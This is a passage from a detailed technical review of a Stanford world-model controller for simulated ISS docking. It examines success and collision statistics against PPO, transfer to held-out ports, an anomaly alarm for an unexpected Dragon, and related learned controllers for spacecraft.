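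Some collisions may also have happened after a good approach, though the paper does not report when they occurred. A flight continues until the capsule docks, leaves the area or runs out of time, and any contact with the structure makes it a failure. Since the planner rarely docked, most of its capsules had to stay clear of the structure until the six minutes were up. If many of them collided while waiting near the port, docking more reliably would also reduce collisions, because docking ends the flight.

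The paper says the planner's score favored avoiding collisions over pointing correctly. The team plans to weight pointing and rotation more carefully, and hopes that this will reduce collisions too. Chip.pl, however, blames the planner's trouble near the port mainly on an overly strict penalty for collision risk, which it says the researchers plan to correct. Simply weakening that penalty would make little sense, because the controller hits the station in almost half of its flights.

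PPO failed in more varied ways. On the training ports, it succeeded in 36% of flights, hit the station in 35%, and did neither in the other 29%. At Harmony forward and Zvezda aft, its approaches stalled 10 to 12 m from the port. At least 27 of the 100 flights to those two ports must still have hit the station, because PPO had at least 87 collisions across all five training ports and only 60 failures of any kind at the three that face Earth.

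At each of the two zenith ports, the PPO capsule left the simulated area in 88% of flights. The policy must have fired the thrusters in ways that carried the capsule away, although training had penalized it 1,000 points for leaving the area. Even from 225 m, the largest starting distance the simulator normally uses, the capsule would have to move another 525 m outward within six minutes to cross the boundary at 750 m. That requires an average speed of about 1.5 m/s, far more than the tide could produce in that time.

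Eddy and colleagues argue that these escapes make PPO's 36% collision rate on the held-out ports look better than it should, because a capsule that leaves before coming near the station can't hit it. The planner never left the area, so all its flights carried a risk of collision.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because some of the capsules that left the area also hit the station. PPO had 54 collisions in its 150 flights to the held-out ports. At most 25 of these were at Unity nadir, where the other 25 flights succeeded, so at least 29 were at the zenith ports. Only 12 flights to the zenith ports stayed inside the area, so at least 17 capsules must have both hit the station and left the area.

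The comparison does not favor either controller on safety. PPO touched the station less often, partly because it often failed to approach the port. In a real mission, abandoning an approach is far better than colliding, provided the capsule leaves along a safe path, but neither controller had a planned way to abort.

### Ports left out of training

On the three held-out ports, the planner succeeded in 40% of flights and PPO in 17%. Eddy and colleagues conclude that the world model transfers to every port, while reinforcement learning transfers only to ports that resemble its training tasks.

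At Unity nadir, the two controllers did about equally well, with 24 successes for the planner and 25 for PPO. The planner's advantage came from the two zenith ports, where it succeeded in 36 of 100 flights and PPO in none.

PPO's failure at those ports is weak evidence of poor generalization, because it also failed at two ports it had trained on. Its results depended on the direction the port faced much more than on whether the port was in its training:

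| Port direction | PPO, training ports | PPO, held-out ports |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the Earth | 60% | 50% |
| Any other direction | 0% | 0% |

The policy learned to approach the station from below and could do so almost as well at a new port as at familiar ones. It did not learn to approach from the front or back, despite training for both. Because it hadn't mastered Harmony forward, its results give little information about how well a competent PPO policy would transfer to Harmony zenith.

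Three of the five training ports face the Earth, so PPO may have converged on the most common type of approach. The team could test this by training a new policy on an equal number of flights from each direction, or on more flights to the ports where the current policy fails. If the new policy reached all five training ports and still flew away from the zenith ports, the claim about reinforcement learning would be much stronger.

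The planner's own success rate also fell clearly, from 61% at the training ports to 40% at the held-out ones. Unfamiliarity may be only part of the reason. At Earth-facing ports, the rate fell only from 53% to 48%. The zenith ports had the lowest rates, but no training port faces the same way, so there is no fair comparison for them. They may be harder because their surroundings are more crowded. Training a second copy of OWM with the zenith ports included would separate the two explanations. If that copy also succeeded in only about 36% of flights there, the difficulty would lie in the approach to those ports rather than in their unfamiliarity.

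The planner succeeded at new ports partly because its design includes the port only in the score. A planner with hand-written equations of motion would have the same advantage, so the trials don't show that this kind of flexibility depends on a learned world model.

Near the held-out ports, OWM's camera images showed modules that appeared only from a distance in its training data. OWM combines image and motion information, so unfamiliar images could have made its motion predictions worse. The planner still reached all three ports, which suggests that any such errors were usually too small to stop it from reaching a port.

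### One training run and three new ports

The intervals in the first table account for chance in the test flights but not in training. Neural networks start from random numbers, and PPO also explores at random, so training the same design twice can produce very different controllers. Eddy and colleagues report docking results for only one trained planner and one trained PPO policy.

In the *SCoCaT* experiments, results varied widely between copies of the same controller. Arora and colleagues trained each controller five times. In simulated docking with a CubeSat, a small box-shaped satellite, four copies of their own method entered and held the target zone on almost every flight, while the fifth never entered it. On the simulated floating vehicle, PPO spent at least a tenth of the time in the target zone on an average of 50% of flights, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between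 copies. A spread that large means some copies were near 100% and others near zero.

In the Stanford trials, PPO never succeeded at four ports and succeeded 50% to 68% of the time at the others. With another training run, it might have succeeded at Harmony forward or failed at Pirs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns against relying on single figures from a few training runs. OWM learns from fixed recordings, which removes one source of variation, but training it from a different starting point could still change its predictions near the station.

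The number of ports is another limit. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot controllers, points out that pooling trials from different tasks treats them as interchangeable. The eight ports are clearly not interchangeable, so the pooled ranges apply only to this mix. PPO succeeded only at Earth-facing ports, which make up four of the eight, so it would look worse on a station with fewer of them and better on one with more.

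The generalization result comes from three held-out ports, two of which face the same way. A thousand more flights to each would measure success there precisely but reveal little about a fourth port. For the same reason, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, recommends counting objects rather than trials in tests on unseen objects.

Adding targets is easy in a simulator. The team could place abstract ports at dozens of points around the station, facing many directions, and hold out a random selection. It could also start both controllers from identical positions with identical sensor errors, which would make differences between them easier to detect. According to the same review, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 57 matched pairs, fewer flights than two independent sets would need.

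The two controllers also flew under different conditions. PPO trained to choose a thrust once a second, whereas the planner could change its thrust 20 times a second. As *Physical AI* notes, changing the control rate changes the system under test. If the trials measured PPO's distance from the port only once a second, they would also have missed some of its closest approaches. At that rate, a capsule flying straight through the port at 0.5 m/s would be recorded within 0.1 m of it only 40% of the time. The paper does not give the rate at which the trials measured distance.

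The starting distance may have put PPO at a further disadvantage. PPO trained on flights that began 100 to 125 m from the station's origin, while the simulator normally uses 100 to 225 m. The paper does not give the starting distances for the trials. If they used the full range, about four in five flights began farther away than any in PPO's training. If they used the shorter range, the planner was tested on easier starts than those in OWM's training data.

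### Comparisons the trials leave out

The trials compare the world model only with a PPO policy, which the team found very hard to train. PPO can do much better on other docking tasks. In *MPC-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Space Robotic Control* (2025), Ramezani, Alandihallaj and colleagues ran more than 1,000 simulated dockings per method with a tanker carrying sloshing fuel. Plain PPO succeeded in 78% of flights, with an average position error of 6 cm. When the researchers also rewarded it for following a path from a conventional planner, success rose to 92%. These rates are not directly comparable with Stanford's because the target was a lone satellite, without a station's many obstacles. Still, PPO might be a stronger baseline in the Stanford trials if it learned to follow a planned route around the station's modules.

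A conventional controller would be an even more useful comparison, since conventional software already docks real spacecraft. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) simulated a small refueling craft and compared their learned policy with a linear quadratic regulator, a textbook method that calculates thrust from the current errors in position and speed, balancing accuracy against effort. The regulator docked on every flight, while the learned policy docked on 79%. But the regulator broke operating limits on 33% of its steps, and the learned policy's overall violation rate was a third of the regulator's. A test against other learned controllers might not have shown this strength and weakness of the learned policy.

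The Stanford team's scripted dock pilot, a conventional controller that produced OWM's training flights, met the full contact conditions in about half of its approaches at the strict distance of 0.1 m. On the same five ports, PPO met them in 11% of approaches and the planner in 3%.

The pilot did not take part in the trials, and the pilot's flights may have had different starting positions and sensor errors. The pilot also made few flights. If the training set contains 35 to 60 of them, the pilot's true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Even a third would be three times PPO's rate and ten times the planner's, so different starting positions would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap.

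The pilot's other approaches ended in collisions, so it hit the station about as often as the planner did. A fair test would fly the pilot from the same starting points as the two learned controllers. The test could also give the pilot a few waypoints around the station before the final approach. If this simple addition prevented most of its collisions, the case for a learned controller at a well-mapped station would be weak.

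The trials also don't show how much the camera helps OWM navigate, or whether it helps at all, because no one has tested a version without images. Such a version might fly just as well, since OWM also receives motion readings and the planner scores only predicted motion. It might even do better at the held-out ports, where the images were least familiar.

The paper reports docking results only for cooperative targets, although it presents its method for non-cooperative targets too and the team trained PPO and OWM for both sensor settings. In the non-cooperative setting, the velocity error of 3 cm/s would shift a 3.2-second prediction by about 10 cm if uncorrected, which is the entire docking tolerance. OWM could average out much of this error, but only if the error varies randomly from step to step.

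The team chose a version of OWM partly by using validation flights that included the held-out ports, but this probably gave the planner only a slight advantage. How the team chose the planner's settings could matter more. If they adjusted the score or the temperature after watching flights to the zenith ports, the 40% would be too optimistic for a new port. The paper describes this tuning as minimal but does not say which ports the team used for it.

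## Detecting a vehicle that should not be there

In the docking trials, the simulated station always looked as it had in OWM's training data. In a smaller experiment, Eddy and colleagues added a second Dragon to the scene to see whether they could detect it from OWM's predictions.

A model trained only on normal scenes will usually predict an unfamiliar one badly, so its uncertainty or errors can serve as an alarm without anyone having to list everything that might go wrong. The idea is older than OWM. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how it might help self-driving cars, which struggle with unexpected situations.

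### Spread and error

An alarm can use two signals, the spread and the prediction error. The spread is the range of outcomes the model predicts, and it is available before the next reading arrives. The prediction error is the gap between the prediction and that reading.

The earlier Kalman filter example has both. The filter predicted a height of 124.4 m and the sensor read 126.4 m, so the prediction error was 2 m. Each value has an uncertainty of 1.24 m, so the two typically differ by about 1.75 m, and a difference of 2 m is not unusual. A reading of 135 m would have differed from the prediction by six times the typical amount and suggested a fault.

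Unlike the filter's spread, a learned model's spread can grow just because a scene looks strange, so it may work as an alarm by itself.

Eddy and colleagues don't make clear which signal they used. They say an alarm is raised when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, which suggests the signal is spread. But they then describe prediction error, a disagreement between prediction and observation that is concentrated on the second Dragon. Their graphs show an "in-distribution score" that falls when the scene is unfamiliar, but they give no formula for it.

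Prediction error seems a more likely signal than the spread of OWM's predictions. If the printed training loss is complete, the one-step predictions hardly vary from draw to draw, so their spread would carry little information. The image decoder also produces a single picture with no uncertainty estimate.

The planner could calculate a spread for each of its 128 predicted flights and avoid those with a large spread. It could not use prediction error this way, because that can be calculated only after the capsule has flown and the camera has recorded the result.

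### An earlier alarm for two-armed robots

The method comes from a robotics study that three of the four OWM authors had worked on. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot that plugs in cables in a data center. They posted the study in March, six months before the docking paper.

Their world model predicts the robot's next camera images and joint readings from its recent images, readings and commands. An existing Nvidia network, the Cosmos Tokenizer, first compresses the images, so Ward and colleagues had to train only about 570,000 parameters. They trained the model only on successful runs.

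For each number z in the compressed next moment, the model predicts a bell curve with a center μ and a width σ. The usual way to train such a model is to minimize

log σ + (z − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term penalizes a needlessly wide curve, and the second penalizes a narrow one that misses the true value. If the model typically misses by 0.1 in some situation, the best σ there is 0.1. The study's formula averages over the model's own samples instead of the true values, which would favor a small σ however bad the prediction was. This is probably a slip, because Ward and colleagues say the aim is to make the true values likely.

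Out-of-this-World-Model tested two scores: the average σ, which measures spread, and the squared difference between the predicted and actual compressed moments, which measures prediction error.

### Setting the threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when someone decides how high is too high. Ward and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method for setting a threshold that limits false alarms. They needed only normal runs that the model had not trained on:

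1. Run the world model on each of these runs and record the score at every moment.
2. Replace each score with a weighted average of the latest 50, with the most recent counting most, so that one odd frame does not trigger the alarm.
3. Keep only the highest averaged score from each run.
4. Sort these highest scores and choose a threshold that most of them fall below, such as 85%.
5. Flag any new run whose highest score exceeds the threshold.

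The guarantee rests on a simple argument about ranks. Suppose there are seven normal runs and the threshold is the highest of their seven scores. If an eighth run is also normal, each of the eight is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is therefore one in eight, or 12.5%. With n runs and the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is

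(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

provided no scores are tied. This holds even if the world model is poor, but it limits only false alarms. A useless score would satisfy it too, while missing most failures.

The argument also requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Moments within a run are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before, so the method reduces every run to a single number. Whole runs stop being exchangeable when conditions change. Ward and colleagues give the examples of worn hardware, drifting sensors, a different environment and changes in how the operator works. After any of these, the real false-alarm rate may differ from the guaranteed one, and engineers would have to recalculate the threshold from new runs.

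### Colored blocks and dropped cables

Ward and colleagues first tried the monitor on Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They trained the model on 1,028 normal runs, then tested it on 512 more and on 2,048 failures, divided equally among four causes: an orange block instead of a blue one, a green block, half the usual friction, and no friction. The average σ was generally higher for all four than for normal runs, so the monitor responded to changes in how the block moved as well as in how it looked. The results appear only as graphs, without a detection rate.

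The second test used a real robot, steered by a technician more than 7,000 miles away. The model learned from 83 normal runs, and most of the failures it had to detect were dropped cables. Ward and colleagues divided another 14 normal runs at random into seven for setting the threshold and seven for testing, and repeated this 32 times. The same nine failed runs served as the other half of every test. These are the average results with an 85% threshold:

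| Score | Normal runs passed | Failed runs flagged | All runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, spread | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| World model, prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Probability under a separate generative model | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Error in reproducing the current images | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Smoothness of motion | 64.7% | 25.3% | 42.6% |

Ward and colleagues highlight that their method flagged 3.8 percentage points more of the failures than the best rival. With only nine failures, one run is 11 points, so the lead is about a third of a run. That is too small to rank the two methods, though both did far better than the simple methods. The share of normal runs passed also varied widely between the 32 divisions, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because seven runs are too few to set a stable threshold.

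Spread did better than prediction error here. Ward and colleagues suggest this is because a prediction can be right by luck in a strange situation, whereas a wide spread is less likely to arise by chance. In one failed run, the spread rose sharply before the cable dropped, while the grippers still appeared to hold it. But it also rose during several harmless attempts to grab the cable, because such attempts were rare in the training data. OWM could give similar false alarms near a port, because few of its training flights get that close.

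### Forty-four out of 45

For the docking test, the Stanford team ran the monitor on 20 approaches with a second Dragon docked at the station and 25 without one. They placed the extra Dragon without regard to whether it could really dock there. The monitor classified 98% of the approaches correctly, which must mean 44 of 45.

The 95% Wilson interval for accuracy runs from 88% to 99.6%. The paper doesn't specify whether the one error was a missed Dragon or a false alarm. If it was a miss, the monitor caught 19 of 20, and its true detection rate could be as low as 76%. If it was a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

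False alarms would matter more in service than in this test, where almost half the approaches contained the extra vehicle. If an unexpected vehicle appeared once in 1,000 approaches, a monitor that wrongly flagged 4% of normal approaches would give about 40 false alarms for each real alarm.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because of how the team set the threshold. They calibrated it on 25 normal flights and scored the monitor on 25 normal flights, but the paper does not say whether these were the same flights. If they were, a good result on the normal flights was almost guaranteed, because a threshold just beyond the most unusual of them would pass all 25, whatever the score measured. Only the 20 flights with the extra Dragon would then test the monitor.

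Even then, the second Dragon clearly affected the score, because no threshold can separate two groups with only one error unless their scores barely overlap. The test might lack an estimate of how often new, normal flights would set off the alarm, but another hundred simulated flights would provide one with little effort.

Rendering the same flights twice, with and without the second Dragon, would also help. The paper doesn't report whether the two groups had similar starting points and destinations. If they didn't, the routes could explain some of the difference in scores.

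### When the alarm would go off

A monitor must warn early enough for the capsule to stop. Seen from the side at 100 m, a Dragon about 4 m wide and 8 m long covers roughly 12 by 24 pixels, or a tenth of a percent of the simulated image. At 20 m it covers between 2% and 3%. A score averaged over the whole image would therefore hardly change at long range. In Eddy and colleagues' example flight, the score falls as the other vehicle grows in view, but they do not report the typical distance at which the score crossed the threshold.

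A late alarm could still be useful on a slow approach, since the capsule can stop within a meter when it is moving at half a meter per second.

It is also unclear from the main graph whether the method could raise an alarm during a flight. According to the caption, each point is the *maximum* in-distribution score of an approach, and flights with the extra Dragon scored lower. If so, a flight counted as abnormal only if its score never got high enough to look normal, which nobody could know until the flight was over. A working alarm would need to use the lowest score so far, or a recent average. The caption may contain a mistake, since taking the maximum would make sense for an uncertainty score, which rises when something is wrong.

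### One kind of surprise

A docked capsule is a large, solid object that stays in view, so it is a fairly easy anomaly to detect with a camera. Other faults would test different abilities.

Glare would test whether the monitor can ignore a harmless change. A flash from a solar panel can alter more of the image than a distant Dragon does. Ward and colleagues warn that their own monitor may raise false alarms over harmless changes such as a new background color.

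A failed thruster would barely change the image but would show up in the motion readings. If one of four thrusters stopped, full thrust would change the capsule's speed by 5.0 mm/s per simulator step instead of 6.7. That difference is smaller than the cooperative sensor's velocity error of 2 mm/s, but it would grow to 3.3 cm/s after a second. The unbalanced push would probably also turn the capsule, which the gyroscopes would register almost at once. A Kalman filter with ordinary equations of motion would detect the same mismatch, so testing with a failed thruster would show whether a learned monitor adds anything.

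A solar array in an unexpected position would be harder to judge. The change might be harmless, or it might put a panel in the capsule's path, and an operator could not tell which from a single score for the whole scene.

The real station also changes for good reasons. A Dragon that docked at Harmony's space-facing port in 2026 carried a pair of new roll-out solar arrays, according to NASA (2026). Docked vehicles are normal too, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) shows six at the station in mid-May. A monitor trained only on images of empty ports would raise an alarm on almost every visit.

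Adding docked ships to the training images would stop those false alarms. But after training on images of ships at every port, OWM might treat a ship already at the arriving capsule's port as normal. The monitor would then need a list of which ports should be occupied.

The monitor also conflicts with the planner's main selling point, its ability to fly to unfamiliar ports. The monitor treats unfamiliar views as a warning, and the modules around a new port are unfamiliar up close. Eddy and colleagues do not say whether their 25 normal flights included the held-out ports. If they didn't, a good approach to one of those ports might set off the alarm.

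### The alarm did not steer the capsule

In this test, the monitor sorted approaches into those with and without a second Dragon. Eddy and colleagues call the second Dragon "uninvolved" and do not say it was at the target port. Some press reports wrongly describe the test as a demonstration of flying. CHIP reports that the system responded effectively when researchers deliberately blocked the target port with another capsule, and *28 000 км/ч и никакого пилота* says it adapted especially well when another ship occupied the port.

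The alarm was not connected to the planner. Eddy and colleagues list connecting them as future work and suggest that the capsule could approach less aggressively as uncertainty rises. For now, the planner might fly the capsule straight into an unexpected vehicle, because it does not score the predicted images and any fixed map of the station it relies on would not show the vehicle.

A world model's predictions can also be too optimistic when a scene changes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven robot world models with conventional simulators. It used small scene changes, such as moving a basket, that made a robot fail more often. In one of the simulators, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the effect on the robot's success rate. A planner that relied on such predictions would continue when it should stop.

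One remedy is to check the predictions before acting on them. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling* (2025) proposes doing this with a separate novelty detector trained on the world model's own data. In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went further by using warnings to choose a robot arm's actions. Their world model predicts what the arm will see and feel over the next 50 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and a second network estimates whether the planned action will lead to trouble such as jamming. Avoiding the riskier actions raised the arm's success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%, without retraining the program that proposed them.

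The second network learned from labeled examples of anomalies, in a dataset where 1,817 of the 2,852 runs contained one. OWM's monitor needs no such examples, which helps when nobody knows what will go wrong. But it can only detect that something looks unfamiliar, not whether it is dangerous.

OWM's training data included crashes, which limits how much the alarm could reduce the planner's ordinary collisions. These happened in almost half of its flights with no strange vehicle present. The moments before a collision partly resemble the training data, so OWM's uncertainty may not rise in time to prevent one. Ward and colleagues trained their model only on successful runs, so an approaching failure differed from the data it was trained on.

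## Other learned controllers for spacecraft and the claim to be first

At least two earlier studies applied world models in space, both from the University of Luxembourg and about a year older than the Stanford paper. They used DreamerV3, which Eddy and colleagues count as a world model and on which they based one of their own comparisons. Eddy and colleagues write three times that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had applied world models in space before them, and they mention neither study in their review of earlier work.

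### Dreamer in orbit

*Space Robotics Bench* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, September 2025) presents an open-source simulator for training space robots. Its tasks range from scooping up lunar soil to landing a spacecraft on limited fuel. In the rendezvous task, a spacecraft approaches a tumbling object and matches its motion.

The team trained DreamerV3, PPO and TD3 (another standard reinforcement learning algorithm) three times each on these tasks, using numerical data such as positions and velocities instead of camera images. For the same number of simulator steps, DreamerV3 reached higher scores and success rates on nearly every task, but its training took 5.3 times as long as PPO's on average. The rendezvous results appear only as learning curves, so it is unclear how precise the spacecraft's final match with its target was. None of the three algorithms solved a harder task, catching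 tumbling debris with an arm mounted on a spacecraft.

The simulator does not model orbital mechanics. Its orbit setting has zero gravity, so a coasting spacecraft moves in a straight line, as in the simplest version of the Stanford simulator. This matters little for a policy that keeps correcting its course, but a world model trained in this simulator would not learn to predict tidal drift.

Orsula and colleagues also tested their controllers on a real four-wheeled rover, which had to follow a moving target point across basalt gravel. At 15 cm/s, the DreamerV3 policy was 3.3 cm off on average, while the policies trained without a world model were 11 to 14 cm off. This is good evidence that a policy trained with a world model can work outside its simulator, although a motion-capture system supplied the rover's position, and a rover can stop when something goes wrong. A policy trained on 512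 different terrains also made smaller errors on the gravel than one trained on a single terrain, whereas OWM learned from a single station.

A month later, *RL-AVIST* (El Hariry, Orsula et al., 2025) used the same simulator to train small satellites to inspect larger spacecraft. The policy controlled eight thrusters. Its 23 inputs were the previous eight thruster commands, the satellite's velocity and rotation rate, and its position and attitude relative to the point it was meant to reach. DreamerV3 again learned fastest and scored highest, with TD3 second and PPO well behind.

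The team then flew the DreamerV3 policy along six paths, including a circle, a spiral and a figure eight. They also flew a version of the policy around models of the ISS, the European probe Venus Express and the Lunar Gateway, a station designed to orbit the Moon. The policy didn't use camera images, although the paper's full title refers to visual inspection. El Hariry and colleagues leave camera images for future work. The reward didn't penalize touching the structure, so the flights around the ISS tested path following but not obstacle avoidance. The paper includes plots of the paths but no error figures.

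El Hariry and colleagues mention two other systems that came before OWM. In 2024, Aborizk and Fitz-Coy published a method that uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent usually learns to predict the effects of its actions as well as how to act, to dock in several phases. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues presented a controller for small satellites that learns a model as it operates and so adapts to changes in the satellite's thrusters, but they demonstrated it only in two dimensions.

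Whether those two count as world models depends on the definition. Eddy and colleagues require a world model to learn to predict both sensor readings and the spacecraft's motion, so a model of motion alone might not qualify. DreamerV3 qualifies even without a camera, because it learns to predict whatever readings it receives.

The claim to be first is therefore wrong as worded. The error was probably an oversight, since neither Luxembourg paper has "world model" in its title.

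### A lunar lander with a movable target

*DreamLander* (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026), from the Florida Institute of Technology, appeared in November 2026, two months after the Stanford paper. It applies DreamerV3 to the last 150 m of a Moon landing and cites Space Robotics Bench as the only earlier use of DreamerV3 for a planetary lander, a precedent that Eddy and colleagues had missed.

Their simulated lander has a mass of 15 tonnes, similar to Apollo's. It starts 130 to 150 m above the ground and up to 20 m off target in each horizontal direction, descending at 1 to 5 m/s. A landing succeeds if the lander touches down within 2 m of the target at less than 0.3 m/s. The abstract presents these limits as if they were the system's accuracy. The lander met them in 92 of 100 test flights. The text also gives a success rate of 98%, which must be a mistake.

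Nehma and colleagues then moved the target by 11 m without retraining the policy, and the lander succeeded in 81 of 100 flights. In the other 19, it came down too fast 12 times and crashed seven times. The team blames uneven ground. The lander tends to descend first and then move sideways just above the surface, where it can hit a rise.

The policy also learned, without being shown, to steer by tilting the lander so that the main engine pushes it sideways. The side thrusters provide at most 800 newtons in any horizontal direction, which is very little for a 15-tonne lander. Hovering in lunar gravity takes about 24,300 newtons, and at a tilt of 5° the main engine also provides about 2,100 newtons of sideways force.

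### What OWM adds

One of OWM's main selling points is that it can fly to a new port when an operator changes only the goal. The DreamLander result shows that a Dreamer policy can do something similar if it receives its position relative to the target as an input. *RL-AVIST* did this too, by training on random commands and then flying set paths. OWM's network, by contrast, never receives the goal, so it can't become tied to the goals in its training data. OWM's test was also harder in one respect, because the new ports were surrounded by station modules, whereas the lander's new target was a short distance away on open ground.

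OWM's use of images is partly new. In one experiment with Space Robotics Bench, a simulated digging robot with two depth cameras scooped up 93% more soil than one without them. Orsula and colleagues used DreamerV3 for such experiments. Because DreamerV3 normally learns to reconstruct its inputs, a world model had probably already predicted camera images for a space robot. None of the Dreamer studies reports predicting camera images for a spacecraft in flight. OWM does, and it predicts the capsule's motion at the same time.

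The controllers differ most clearly in how they use their predictions. A Dreamer policy trains on imagined flights and then chooses its actions directly, whereas OWM's planner has no trained policy and compares imagined flights while controlling the spacecraft. A precedent also seems most likely on this point, because El Hariry and colleagues' one-line description of the 2024 docking method leaves unclear whether it planned with its model.

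The anomaly alarm appears to be new for spacecraft, though Ward and colleagues had already built one for a robot on Earth. None of the Dreamer studies used its world model to detect unfamiliar scenes.

A more defensible claim would be that OWM is the first known system to dock a simulated spacecraft by planning in a world model that predicts both camera images and motion. Eddy and colleagues could also claim that their simulator is more realistic than Space Robotics Bench, because it adds real orbital mechanics and a detailed collision model of the ISS. They contrast their GPU simulator with earlier ones that run on CPUs, but Space Robotics Bench also uses GPUs and can run more than 100,000 steps of its landing task per second.

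Both Luxembourg studies found that DreamerV3 did better than PPO on spacecraft tasks, so a Dreamer policy would have been a stronger baseline for OWM's planner in the Stanford trials than PPO was. Eddy and colleagues had already trained a Dreamer-style model, but they compared it with OWM only on prediction. They could train a policy inside that model and fly it to the same eight ports. If it did as well as the planner, the advantage over PPO would come from learning a world model of any kind. If it failed at the zenith ports as PPO did, the case for planning would be stronger.

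### Other ways to learn a rendezvous

Most learned controllers for rendezvous have no world model. The main approaches differ in what the network learns and how much engineers must supply.

| Approach | What the network learns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| World model with a planner, as in OWM | What the sensors will report after each thrust | Recorded flights of any quality, and a score for each goal |
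| World model with a policy, as in Dreamer | The same kind of prediction, plus how to act | A simulator to practice in, and a reward |
| Imitation | What an expert would do next | Flights by a good controller |
| Trajectory proposal | A rough version of a good path | Thousands of optimized paths, the equations of motion and an optimizer |
| Instruction translation | Nothing about spaceflight; it uses an existing language model | A hand-built list of maneuvers, planning software and an optimizer |

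The success rates reported for these methods can't be used to rank them, because the studies measured success on different tasks. The Stanford trials tested approaches to a crowded station, while success in other studies can mean matching the wording of a command or stopping near a lone satellite with nothing in the way.

### Copying an expert

In January 2026, a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology posted *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration*, which describes a method that learns from only 50 flights by an expert. The expert is a model predictive controller, a conventional program that repeatedly uses the equations of motion to calculate the best thrusts for the period ahead. Each flight lasts 250 seconds, so the training set totals about three and a half hours.

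The network learns to predict where the expert would go next. Every tenth of a second, it predicts positions, velocities, attitudes and rotation rates for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds, and a simpler controller steers toward them. Up to 500 predictions therefore cover any given moment, and the method averages them.

Both the long predictions and the averaging were essential. The team measured the final error as the distance from the target in meters plus the speed in meters per second. It averaged 1.2 over five flights, compared with zero for the expert. The error rose to 38 when the network predicted only 100 steps at a time, and to 79 without averaging. A simple network that copied one step at a time had an error of 39.

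The copy handled noise much better than the expert it learned from. When the researchers added more random error to the readings, the copy's final error barely changed, while the expert's rose to an average of 285. The standard deviation across the expert's five flights was 331, so some must have gone far off course while others did much better. The test probably understates how well the expert would do in practice, because it seems to have acted directly on the noisy readings. A real spacecraft would first smooth them with a Kalman filter, and the copy's averaging has a similar effect.

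An error of about a meter is too large for docking, and the Harbin team says the method is not yet accurate enough for the most demanding close approaches. The method would also be harder to redirect than OWM, because its network receives no description of the port. If a port required a different route, the network would probably have to be trained on new expert flights.

### Proposing a path for an optimizer to correct

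The Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer, from a Stanford group led by Simone D'Amico and Marco Pavone, leaves the final decision to a conventional optimizer, which is software that searches for the path that uses the least fuel within set limits. Avoiding an obstacle makes the search difficult because there may be several separate routes around it. The usual method, sequential convex programming, starts from a guessed path and replaces the hard problem with a simpler one that is accurate near that path. It solves the simpler problem, uses the solution as its new guess and repeats. A bad first guess can lead to a route that wastes fuel or to no solution.

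The transformer, trained on thousands of optimized paths, generates a first path for the optimizer to correct. It builds this path step by step, predicting each thrust from the motion so far, the fuel still to be spent and the number of safety violations still to come.

In December 2025, the group extended the method to commands in plain English with a system called SAGES, described in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025). Its transformer also takes an instruction as input, such as to approach the target over 4.7 orbits and then circle it. When correcting the proposed path, the optimizer balances saving fuel against staying close to that path, to preserve what the operator asked for. The group trained the spacecraft version on about 90,000 pairs of commands and paths, covering six kinds of maneuver.

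The spacecraft had to stay at least 25 m from its target throughout the maneuver, and to stay clear while drifting for a full orbit after any burn, even one that cut out partway. On commands with new wording, between 7% and 23% of the transformer's paths met these requirements before correction, depending on the maneuver, compared with at most 2% of conventional first guesses. The optimizer then reached a safe path in 94% to 100% of cases when it started from the transformer's guess, and in 85% to 95% when it started from the conventional one.

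The abstract reports that over 90% of paths matched their commands, but that figure depends on how strictly the group checked them. With tolerances three times as wide as those used to create the training data, five of the six maneuvers matched at least 92% of the time. The sixth, a flyby that keeps a safe sideways separation, matched 62% of the time. With the original tolerances, the rates ranged from 12% to 95%. When the group set the optimizer to save fuel and ignore the proposed path, three maneuvers never matched.

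SAGES has its own alarm, which checks the command instead of the camera image. It compares the meaning of each command with the training examples and rejects any that are too different. In a test, it rejected every command to collide with the target or to grab it. The filter is needed because, as Takubo and colleagues found, the transformer's performance falls quickly when commands call for kinds of behavior it has not learned.

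The group also tested SAGES on a robot that glides over a granite table with almost no friction. A small onboard-style computer took 2 to 3 seconds to propose a path and another 5 to 8 seconds to correct it. A simple controller then followed the corrected path. This is fast enough to plan a maneuver lasting hours but far too slow to replace OWM's planner, which must produce a new plan every 0.4 seconds.

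OWM learns how the spacecraft moves and uses a search to choose thrusts, while the transformer learns which thrusts to choose and uses known equations to calculate the motion. The optimizer also enforces its safety limits on every path it accepts, whereas OWM's planner only favors flights that score better. However, the optimizer's guarantee depends on the quality of the equations and limits that engineers give it.

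### Turning instructions into maneuvers

The same group's next system, *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, October 2026), gives the neural network a smaller role. It uses existing language models without training them on spaceflight. The language model reads an operator's command and fills in a form with the maneuvers, durations, positions and limits that the command mentions, leaving everything else blank.

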